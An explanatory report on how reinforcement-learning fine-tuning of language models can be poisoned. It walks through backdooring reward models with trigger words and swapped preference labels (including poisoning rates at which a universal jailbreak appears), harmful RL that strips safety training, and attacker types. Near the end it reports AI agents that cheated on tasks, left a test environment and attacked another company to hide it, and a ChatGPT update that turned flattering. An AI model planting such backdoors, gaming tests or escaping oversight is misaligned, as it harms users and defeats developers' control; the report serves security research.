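# Security of reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models against deliberate manipulation

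## How does RL fine-tuning work, and where can someone interfere with it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning adjusts an existing language model. The developer has the model write several answers to a prompt, scores them, and changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RL fine-tuning to make models follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, and solve mathematics and programming problems. It became widely known through ChatGPT in late 2022, and the amount of computing developers use for it has grown quickly since.

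The scores guide the training, so anyone who can influence them can influence the finished model. Someone can also interfere through the prompts, which determine the situations training covers, or through the sampled answers if the developer accepts them from outside. A dishonest rater and a customer who rents a training service have access to different parts of this process.

### From pretraining to the reward model

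A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model does little besides continue the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a pretrained Llama 3.1 model that correctly completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" but then goes off topic, producing text about governors, senators and a deadline in a gambling law.

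Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this into a model that answers questions. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate them. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one, so the usual next step is to collect comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. For another dataset of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine model answers at a time, and each ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

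Those pairs train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, $r_\phi$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The predicted probability that an answer wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives each answer a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance.

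The formula also shows why a false label has a strong effect. Suppose the reward model already rates the better answer 2 points higher. An honest label for that pair pushes the gap wider with a strength of only 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If a rater swaps the label, it pushes the gap narrower with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much. Honest labels normally outnumber false ones and correct the score, so a single malicious rater needs some way to avoid being outvoted. False labels also don't look odd on inspection, because honest raters often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

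### The reinforcement learning step

With a reward model in hand, the developer starts RL from the SFT model. In this setting the language model goes by the name "policy", meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and each answer sampled from it during training is a completion. When the rewards come from a reward model that stands in for human raters, the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its goal as

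$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own completions, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. If the policy has made a completion ten times as likely as it was at the start, that completion contributes a log-ratio of 2.3 to the average.

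The KL penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. To test how unreliable a reward model can become on other text, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used RL to train an attacking model to find strings that a reward model overrates. The targeted reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. It gave an average score of +43.78 to the attacker's strings, which were obvious gibberish, and +17.48 to answers written by GPT-5. Random strings scored about −3.4, so strangeness alone does not explain the high scores. Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty and passed the attacker's output through a scrambled vocabulary, so an ordinary training run would be unlikely to find the same strings.

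Ouyang and colleagues pursued this goal with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that moves the policy in small steps. For each token PPO uses an advantage $A$, which measures how much better things went than a baseline predicted. It also uses the ratio $\rho$ of the token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced the sample. PPO then maximises the average of

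$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Once a probability has moved by more than the fraction $\varepsilon$ in the direction that improves the objective, clipping removes any gain from moving it further. The KL penalty is subtracted from the reward at each token. PPO's baseline comes from a value model, typically a second network about as large as the policy.

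Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed that second network. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ completions for the same prompt and lets them serve as one another's baseline:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A completion that beats its group's average gets a positive advantage, and one that falls below it gets a negative one. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, so rewards of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the completions would otherwise receive equal rewards, corrupting the reward by a very small amount can therefore have the same effect as corrupting it by a large one.

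GRPO is mainly used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program replaces the reward model. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a stored one; for code, it runs tests. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as $r_i = f(a_i, a_i^*)$, where $a_i$ is the model's final answer and $a_i^*$ is the reference answer. The reward is usually 1 or 0, and the formula does not include the text that leads up to the answer.

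Modern recipes chain these stages together. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had a far larger RLVR stage, followed by another round of SFT and a final RL stage that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models. Other models, including GPT-4o, generated much of the Tülu 3 SFT data. A developer who works this way depends on data and tools from many sources.

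### Preference tuning, which is not quite RL

Two popular methods skip the reward model and the fresh sampling. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, trains on stored pairs with the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

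This is the reward model's loss again, with the policy's own log-ratio standing where the score stood. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, needs even less: a single answer and a mark for desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs-up. With $f = +1$ or $-1$ for the mark, its loss has the form

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - z_0]\big)$$

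where $z_0$ is a reference point for the prompt.

RL in the strict sense samples from the policy as it changes and scores the outputs. DPO and KTO instead train on a fixed set of answers that somebody has already judged, so they are not strictly RL. Shao and colleagues found a practical effect of this difference when they compared two versions of a simpler method, one that trained on samples from the starting model and one that kept sampling from the current model. The two performed about equally at first, but the second did clearly better once the policy had changed.

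An attacker's false label acts directly on the policy in preference tuning, but in RLHF it takes two steps to do so. The label must first distort the reward model, and the policy must then produce completions that the distorted model rewards. The literature blurs this distinction. For example, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes its results as evidence of the fragility of RLHF, but its experiments train with KTO and DPO. The results therefore apply directly to preference tuning and only by extension to RL.

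### One score for the whole completion

Suppose four completions to a mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the GRPO advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO applies each advantage to every token of its completion. If a correct solution opens with an irrelevant sentence, the update raises the probability of both that sentence and the arithmetic.

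Each answer receives a single score, which applies to everything in it, including irrelevant sentences. In honest training, the effect on an irrelevant sentence mostly cancels out, because the sentence appears about as often in wrong answers, which score −1, as in right ones, which score +1. If it appears more often in right answers, the model learns to produce it more often. An attacker therefore does not have to corrupt the checker, only to get the unwanted content into answers that pass. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, identify this single score as the root of their attacks on shared GRPO training.

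Other algorithms reduce this problem but don't remove it. PPO's value model lets credit vary along a completion, though the reward model still scores the completion as a whole. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, but a stray phrase within a step can still share that step's credit. Preference tuning has the same weakness. Hillel and colleagues counted an answer as poisoned even when it mixed false content with correct statements, reasoning that training reinforces all of the answer's tokens.

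### Only sampled behaviour gets reinforced

SFT can teach a model to produce text that it would never have written, because the developer supplies the text. RL in its standard form has no such route. It raises or lowers the probability of completions that the policy itself has produced. Rafailov and colleagues' solution of the KL-penalised goal makes the point in one line:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

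The ideal policy is the starting policy with each completion's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, so a completion with zero probability under the starting policy still has zero probability under the ideal one.

In practice, a behaviour that appears very rarely is nearly as hard to reinforce as one that never appears. If a behaviour has a 1% chance of appearing in any one completion, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of eight is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of groups, all eight completions earn the same score, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no signal.

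The expected push can be worked out for a simple two-way choice, in which the policy either shows the behaviour and earns 1 or does not and earns 0. Let a single parameter set the probability $p$ through the logistic function. A completion with the behaviour occurs with probability $p$; its advantage over the average reward is $1-p$, and the slope of its log-probability is also $1-p$. For a completion without the behaviour, which occurs with probability $1-p$, both quantities are $-p$. The average push is therefore

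$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

That is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%, a ratio of 25 to 1.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the curve. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards the size of a GRPO update on a prompt is proportional to the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of the $G$ completions pass. On average, and for large groups, that gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which also peaks at an even split but falls away more gently. The chance of a silent group, one in which all the rewards agree, is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight these formulas give:

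| Chance of the behaviour in one completion | Appears at least once in eight | Silent group | Average GRPO push | p(1−p), without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 92.3% | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0.117 | 0.048 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 43.0% | 0.209 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.8% | 0.464 | 0.250 |

A rare success gets a large advantage when it appears: +2.65 for one pass in a group of eight, against −0.38 for each failure. Silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward and so has zero advantage, are common in honest training too. Bay and Yearick estimate a rate of 44% at group size eight on Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 problems with recorded solve rates. Their exact formula describes a single update and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and they checked the training dynamics only in a toy simulation, not on a language model. Reward models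 return graded scores, so exact ties occur mainly with pass-or-fail rewards, but neither kind of reward can reinforce an answer that never appears.

The behaviour an attacker wants must therefore appear sometimes but not always, since RL can't reinforce what never appears or increase what always does. Hillel and colleagues state this as a design condition for their attack. Safety training seldom eliminates harmful behaviour, which helps the attacker. Guo and colleagues sampled aligned models repeatedly and found that harmful answers surfaced as the number of samples grew. Defenders can use the same requirement. In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce the variety of a model's answers to harmful requests before release, so that a later attacker has little variation to reward.

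### Who can interfere, and with what

Poisoning means planting corrupted examples, labels or completions in a model's training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in this way, and the trigger is the input pattern that switches it on. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Besides hiding the behaviour, a trigger keeps false labels from competing with honest labels on similar prompts, as they would if they were scattered over ordinary prompts. If every false label is on a prompt that contains the trigger, no honest rater's label contradicts it.

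Researchers have considered six kinds of attacker. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies annotators, the paid raters whose comparisons train the reward model. In BadGPT, an early backdoor attack from 2023, the attacker supplies the reward model.

| Attacker | Controls | Does not control | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | The prompts they write and the label on each pair of answers | The answers themselves, and the scores during RL | Rando and Tramèr |
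| Ordinary user | Their prompts and their ratings | The text of the answers, which the model always writes | Hillel and colleagues |
| Supplier of data or reward models | Prompts and reference answers in a dataset, or a reward model that others download | The training run and the completions sampled in it | Guo and colleagues (data); BadGPT (reward model) |
| Participant in shared training | The completions it submits to the common pool | The scoring rule and the other participants' models | Blagoev and colleagues |
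| Paying customer | Prompts, rewards and some settings, through an RL service | The weights, and any checks the provider runs | Feng and colleagues |
| Holder of open weights | The whole training run | Whatever the developer built into the weights before release | Feng and colleagues |

The sampling limit constrains the annotator and the user most, because they can only react to what the model produces. A participant in shared training can avoid this limit because several parties pool their completions. This attacker can write a completion by hand and have the other parties' models train on it as if those models had sampled it.

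Each row also depends on assumptions about the victim. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the RL stage and does not check for hostile labels. Hillel and colleagues assume that a provider trains on ratings from the public. Developers can prevent some of these attacks with little effort. For example, Ouyang and colleagues took their RL prompts from customers of OpenAI's public interface and used at most 200 from each customer, though they describe this limit as part of preparing the dataset and do not mention attackers.

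Unlike the other attackers, the paying customer and the holder of open weights control the training themselves, and the rewards work as these attackers intend. They usually aim for harmful RL, which is RL fine-tuning with rewards that favour harmful answers. It removes the model's safety alignment, the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. RL as a service, a paid interface where the customer supplies prompts and rewards and the provider trains the model, makes this possible without access to the weights. Feng and colleagues list products from OpenAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines as examples. These attackers rarely need a trigger because they have no one to hide the behaviour from, except perhaps the provider.

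### How researchers measure an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has corrupted. Rates can mislead when datasets differ in size, so it helps to know the number of corrupted examples too. Two hundred poisoned examples made up 10% of the training set in one of Hillel and colleagues' experiments and about 2% on average in Guo and colleagues'. Blagoev and colleagues measure the rate differently, as the share of completions that come from dishonest participants.

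The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the attacked model shows the attacker's behaviour. It needs to be compared with the rate in unpoisoned models. Guo and colleagues' trigger drew harmful answers from such models 9% to 25% of the time, so only the rise above that level is due to the poisoning. Definitions also vary between experiments. In Hillel and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, success means a shift in probability towards the false option. When an attack aims to make a model long-winded, Blagoev and colleagues plot answer length as the attack success rate. Equal percentages from different papers may therefore reflect different amounts of damage.

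A backdoor that ruins the model would be easy to notice, so most experiments also test behaviour without the trigger. Guo and colleagues report what they call clean accuracy, which measures how safely the model behaves on prompts without the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. Studies of harmful RL usually measure general ability as well as harmfulness because, as Feng and colleagues explain, a model that has lost its reasoning along with its refusals is of little use for complicated harmful tasks.

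The natural measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Random guessing gets 50%, so accuracy well below that on triggered prompts means the reward model now prefers the worse answers. To measure the finished language model, Rando and Tramèr score its answers with a separate reward model that they trained on clean data. They delete the trigger from the prompt before scoring, so that any change in the score comes from the answer alone. Hillel and colleagues use GPT-4o to judge open-ended answers and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

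## Why was RL fine-tuning studied for performance before security?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RL fine-tuning, in November 2022. The next year, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to plant a backdoor through the same kind of training in *BadGPT*. They described their attack as the first of its kind on language models and remarked that the security of RL fine-tuning "remains largely unexplored." They were concerned about dishonest suppliers, because ChatGPT's weights were secret and few people could afford to train a rival, so many would download a substitute or a ready-made reward model.

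Their policy was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and their reward model was DistilBERT, a compressed text classifier. They used IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labeled positive or negative, in place of human preferences. They corrupted 10% of the reward model's training data so that it gave high scores to wrong labels whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. Then they fine-tuned GPT-2 against that model, using the trigger to activate the reward model's backdoor.

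| | Clean accuracy without the attack | Clean accuracy with the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 92.72% | 92.47% | 97.23% |
| GPT-2 after RL | 93.76% | 92.64% | 98.37% |

Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary reviews that the model judges correctly, fell by about one point at most, so a routine test would have been unlikely to expose the backdoor.

The experiment shows that a corrupted reward model can pass a backdoor on to the policy, but it is weak evidence of how hard that would be with a modern chatbot. The models were small and had only two possible answers, so the attacker's choice came up often during sampling, whereas a safety-trained model may rarely produce a harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr, who attacked chat models later that year, found it much harder to get a backdoor from the reward model into the policy than to poison the reward model. Shi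 and colleagues also give no attack success rate for unpoisoned models. If they tested the trigger only on negative reviews, an unpoisoned model would have labeled perhaps 6% of them positive by mistake. On an even mix of positive and negative reviews, it would have labeled about half positive.

The attacker in this experiment controls the whole training process, which no rater or user does. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected in *RLHFPoison* that annotators can typically change only the rankings. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added in *Best-of-Venom* that a developer could easily find an artificial trigger word and that the wrong labels would raise suspicion.

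### Earlier work on poisoned rewards

The claim to be first holds only for language models. Researchers had long studied reward poisoning of RL agents, programs that learn to act in games, simulations and control tasks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, cite work going back to 2008. In their own set-up, an attacker sits between the agent and its environment and changes each reward $r_t$ to $r_t+\delta_t$, where the change can be no larger than $\Delta$. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. They prove that the agent eventually learns the correct behaviour, whatever the attacker does, if

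$$\Delta \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a\neq \pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a)\Big]$$

The bracket is the gap between the best action and the next best, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. When decisions are independent, as when a model gives one answer to one prompt, $\gamma$ is 0 and the threshold is half the gap. This is because the attacker can lower the better option by $\Delta$ and raise the worse one by $\Delta$, so the attack needs $2\Delta$ to exceed the gap. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, no change smaller than 0.5 can reverse the order. Two answers that deserve the same reward have no gap to protect them. GRPO is not Q-learning, but it is also vulnerable when answers deserve equal rewards, because it divides by the standard deviation.

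Other researchers soon relaxed the assumptions about what the attacker knows. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment, and *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied how agents can be defended. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) made agents learn poor behaviour in simulated control tasks by corrupting the rewards on a small fraction of training steps. The attacked algorithms included PPO, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT the same year. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from January 2023, has a section on attacks against reward functions.

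Wang and colleagues noted in 2023 that reward poisoning was familiar in RL generally but "not well explored" for the human preference data used in RLHF of language models. The reason has to be inferred from how the attacks differ. In classical reward poisoning, the attacker directly changes the reward the agent receives, while a dishonest rater in RLHF can affect that reward only through the reward model.

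The classical proofs also rely on exploration. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a random policy that visits every combination infinitely often. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers, but it samples only the few to which it already assigns high probability.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, eventually carried the theory across. They write the attacker's problem as

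$$\min_{D}\;|D| \quad\text{such that}\quad \big\|\pi^\dagger - L(\bar D\cup D,\,\mu)\big\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

The attacker adds as few false preference pairs $D$ as possible to the clean data $\bar D$ so that the training method $L$, starting from the policy $\mu$, ends within $\epsilon$ of the attacker's target $\pi^\dagger$. For RLHF without a KL penalty, the bounds on the number of pairs depend on the number of possible situations and actions, so they are of little use for language. With the penalty, the bounds depend instead on the penalty's strength and the target's distance from the starting policy. The results also suggest that DPO stays closer to its starting policy than RLHF does when the target is distant. The analysis assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the attacker can write an answer with any chosen features, so it does not give a poisoning rate for a real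 chatbot.

Meanwhile, the older field has continued to work on its own problems. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies decision problems with a linear structure, and *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tests printed triggers on a small wheeled robot.

### Reasons for the lag

Part of the delay arose because few people had reason to attack RLHF before it was used to train a product with millions of users. BadGPT appeared soon after that, but research then grew slowly, which needs further explanation.

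One cause may be that developers and researchers regarded RLHF as the safety measure. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the main way developers tried to make models safe before release, and reports relatively little public work that systematically set out its flaws. A year later, *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) still referred to "security-enhanced" RLHF. These papers document that attitude, but its role in discouraging people from attacking RLHF is a reasonable inference. Casper and colleagues did warn that a single evaluator could plant a backdoor, though they said nobody yet knew how feasible this was.

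The evidence on cost is more direct, because researchers say in their papers what they could not afford. Rando and Tramèr could not reproduce the collection of human feedback, which needs a pool of workers and a series of models, so they altered an existing public dataset. They also limited their reward models to 7 billion parameters in the full RL experiments to save money. Wang and colleagues used eight data-centre GPUs to train models based on a 7-billion-parameter model. Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced PPO with a simpler procedure that samples 32 answers per prompt and trains on the best one.

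Poisoning an SFT dataset requires none of this machinery, and attacks on SFT were already well developed. According to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), earlier researchers had achieved near-perfect success by poisoning under 1% of the SFT examples. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that the cost of annotation also pushes developers towards public preference datasets, which an outsider can contaminate.

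Malicious labels may have seemed harmless because reward models can tolerate many random errors in human labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly swapped preference labels in four public datasets and found that reward models performed well until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

The loss function explains why random label errors can leave accuracy unchanged. If 90% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B and a random 30% of labels are swapped, the share favouring A falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. The score gap that the reward model learns shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66, but A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Shen and colleagues saw this pattern, with predictions drifting towards 50% without reversing.

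An attacker chooses which labels to swap. If they swap every label on prompts with a trigger, the share favouring A on those prompts is 10% and the learned gap is −2.2. The reward model is then confidently wrong on those prompts, but its overall accuracy barely changes.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, give developers a further reason to tolerate bad labels. They put the usual noise rate at 20–40% and found that DPO still improved a model when 45% of labels were wrong. At high noise rates, however, ten more points of noise could lower performance by 20 to 30 points. Both studies treat noise as accidental, and neither concludes that malicious labels are safe. Both also came after BadGPT, so they illustrate a way of thinking about bad labels but cannot have caused the original gap between performance and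 security research.

The closest documented belief of this kind concerns pretraining. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had assumed an attacker must corrupt a fixed percentage of the data, until an experiment that year showed that a small number of documents was enough regardless of model size.

Benchmarks probably played a part too, although the evidence is circumstantial. RewardBench, which Shen and colleagues used, has a safety category alongside chat and reasoning, but it tests whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, not how easily a saboteur could change that ranking. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for poisoned preference data, arrived more than two years after InstructGPT, and its comparison of algorithms covered DPO and four related methods that also don't sample new responses during training. Even in 2026, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a table of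 common errors in preference data that lists wordiness, misplaced confidence, conflicting goals and drifting standards, but not sabotage.

Finally, an attacker needs access to the training pipeline. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that attacks on later training stages assume an attacker who can alter a part of the pipeline that ordinary web users cannot, whereas anyone can publish a web page. Researchers worried about outsiders therefore had good reason to study pretraining first. This argument is weaker for developers who train on public preference datasets or on their users' ratings.

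### Has anyone poisoned a real RL run?

Reports of data poisoning are common by late 2026, but none of the known cases discussed here involves an outsider corrupting the rewards or feedback of a language model's RL run. The closest early case is Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to repeat racist and misogynistic remarks in 2016. Zhang and colleagues cited Tay in 2020 as a real-world example of reward poisoning but did not show that it learned from rewards.

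Most recent cases involve text that models might learn from. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an April 2026 entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in large models, and does not mention RL. 0DIN, a security research group, claimed that DeepSeek's R1 model had learned a jailbreak from prompts placed in public code repositories. Its evidence was that the jailbreak worked without an internet connection, which suggests exposure during training but does not show at which stage. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* covers a protest movement that targets web data, and ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a pro-Russian network's efforts to get its material into chatbots.

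When RL has gone wrong in public, the cause was the developer's own rewards. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had unintentionally become too flattering after training that drew partly on user ratings. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises an October 2026 report in Fortune, describes OpenAI agents that left a test environment in July and attacked another company to hide their cheating. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that an agent that could not solve a task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat.

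The absence of a known attack is weak evidence that none has happened. Backdoors are designed to stay hidden, and companies rarely publish the feedback they train on. Financiarul also reports that companies run tens of thousands of RL exercises at once and rely on other AI models to monitor them, so a tampered reward could easily escape notice. Still, the lack of a public case probably made it harder to argue for spending money on the problem.

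### Does "largely unexplored" still hold?

Several groups have attacked RLHF and DPO with poisoned preference data since 2023, so security research has not lagged in that area. Newer papers vary the trigger; for example, *GREAT* (2025) uses emotional cues. Other papers study harmful RL, including *Fight Fire with Fire* (2025), which presents an attack using GRPO and proposes a defence. Security research on RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) came later. Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024, and in 2026 Guo and colleagues presented their backdoor as the first to target RLVR.

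That delay may come partly from a narrow idea of the threat. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* calls GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". That is true when a program supplies the rewards, because there are no preference labels to corrupt. But this robustness does not protect against someone who plants prompts and reference answers, as Guo and colleagues did.

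Surveys have been slower to change. One of the 16 rows in Zhao and colleagues' 2024 table of backdoor research covers RL. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, cover RL and alignment in one short subsection. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites only two papers on backdoors in RLHF reward models, BadGPT and Rando and Tramèr, both from 2023. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, lists Rando and Tramèr's attack among a wider set that includes attacks on pretraining and preference tuning.

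*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes RLHF in its scope and sorts attackers by four kinds of access: to training data, to model weights, to the channels through which people share add-on components, and to a fine-tuning interface where the customer uploads data. None of the four describes a customer who writes the reward function, although providers now sell fine-tuning that allows this.

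## Can a dishonest rater plant a hidden behaviour?

A dishonest rater can plant a hidden behaviour in laboratory versions of RLHF, but changing the finished chatbot takes about ten times as many false labels as corrupting the reward model. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, which most later work builds on, the attacker is one of the annotators who write prompts and pick the better of two answers. The attacker adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the safer one. If the attack works, the chatbot answers dangerous requests on any subject when they contain the secret word and refuses them otherwise. Earlier backdoors, including BadGPT, changed a single narrow behaviour, such as the verdict on a film review.

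### The reward model gives way at 212 false labels

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest rater using the harmlessness portion of a public Anthropic dataset, which has about 42,500 comparisons. In each comparison, a worker had written a prompt and chosen the less harmful of two answers. For a random share of these, the researchers added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels. They trained reward models on the result, starting from LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested them on about 2,200 held-out comparisons with and without the word.

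| Share poisoned | Examples (approx.) | 7B accuracy, no trigger | 7B accuracy, trigger | 13B accuracy, trigger | 7B: progress towards full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 66% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 67% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% | 75% |
| 4% | 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% | 92% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% | 97% |
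| 10% | 4,250 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% | 99% |

The last column follows from simple arithmetic. If the trigger reversed all the 7B model's verdicts, its accuracy would fall from 73.3% to 26.7%. With 212 poisoned examples, accuracy falls by two thirds of that amount, and beyond 5% poisoning there are almost no verdicts left to reverse. Accuracy without the trigger stays at about 74% throughout, so an ordinary evaluation would not reveal the attack. Six other trigger strings, one of them a single token, gave similar results.

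### Why the chat model holds out until 5%

Rando and Tramèr then trained chat models with PPO against the 7B reward models and compared the chat models' answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger word. The backdoor appeared only once they had poisoned about 5% of the data (some 2,100 examples), and it was stronger at 10%.

The gap arises because a rater controls neither the answers nor their scores during RL. For the attack to work, the policy must itself write a harmful answer to a prompt containing the trigger, and the reward model must score that answer above a harmless one.

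Neither condition holds reliably at a 0.5% poisoning rate. The reward model still ranks 42.5% of triggered pairs correctly. When it ranks a pair wrongly, the gap between the two scores is smaller than at higher poisoning rates, which gives PPO a weaker signal. The policy also gets few chances to learn the behaviour, because PPO reuses the raters' prompts and only 212 prompts in the whole run contain the trigger word. For example, if PPO sampled one completion per prompt and the policy answered 5% of triggered prompts harmfully, the run would contain about 11 harmful completions to reward, compared with about 106 at the higher poisoning rate. RLHF also has to tolerate frequent disagreement among raters, and Rando and Tramèr suggest that this tolerance may weaken the effect of deliberately false labels.

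Their further tests, most of them at a 3% poisoning rate, where the standard attack fails, help to separate these causes:

- Two passes of PPO instead of one made the attack work, but less well than one pass at 5%. Two passes over 3% of the data include about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than the 2,130 in one pass over 5%. Exposure alone therefore does not explain the threshold, and the quality of the reward model must matter too.
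- Poisoning only prompts about murder also worked at 3%. The backdoor was strong on that topic and spread poorly to others.
- Training the model to be helpful as well as harmless made no difference.
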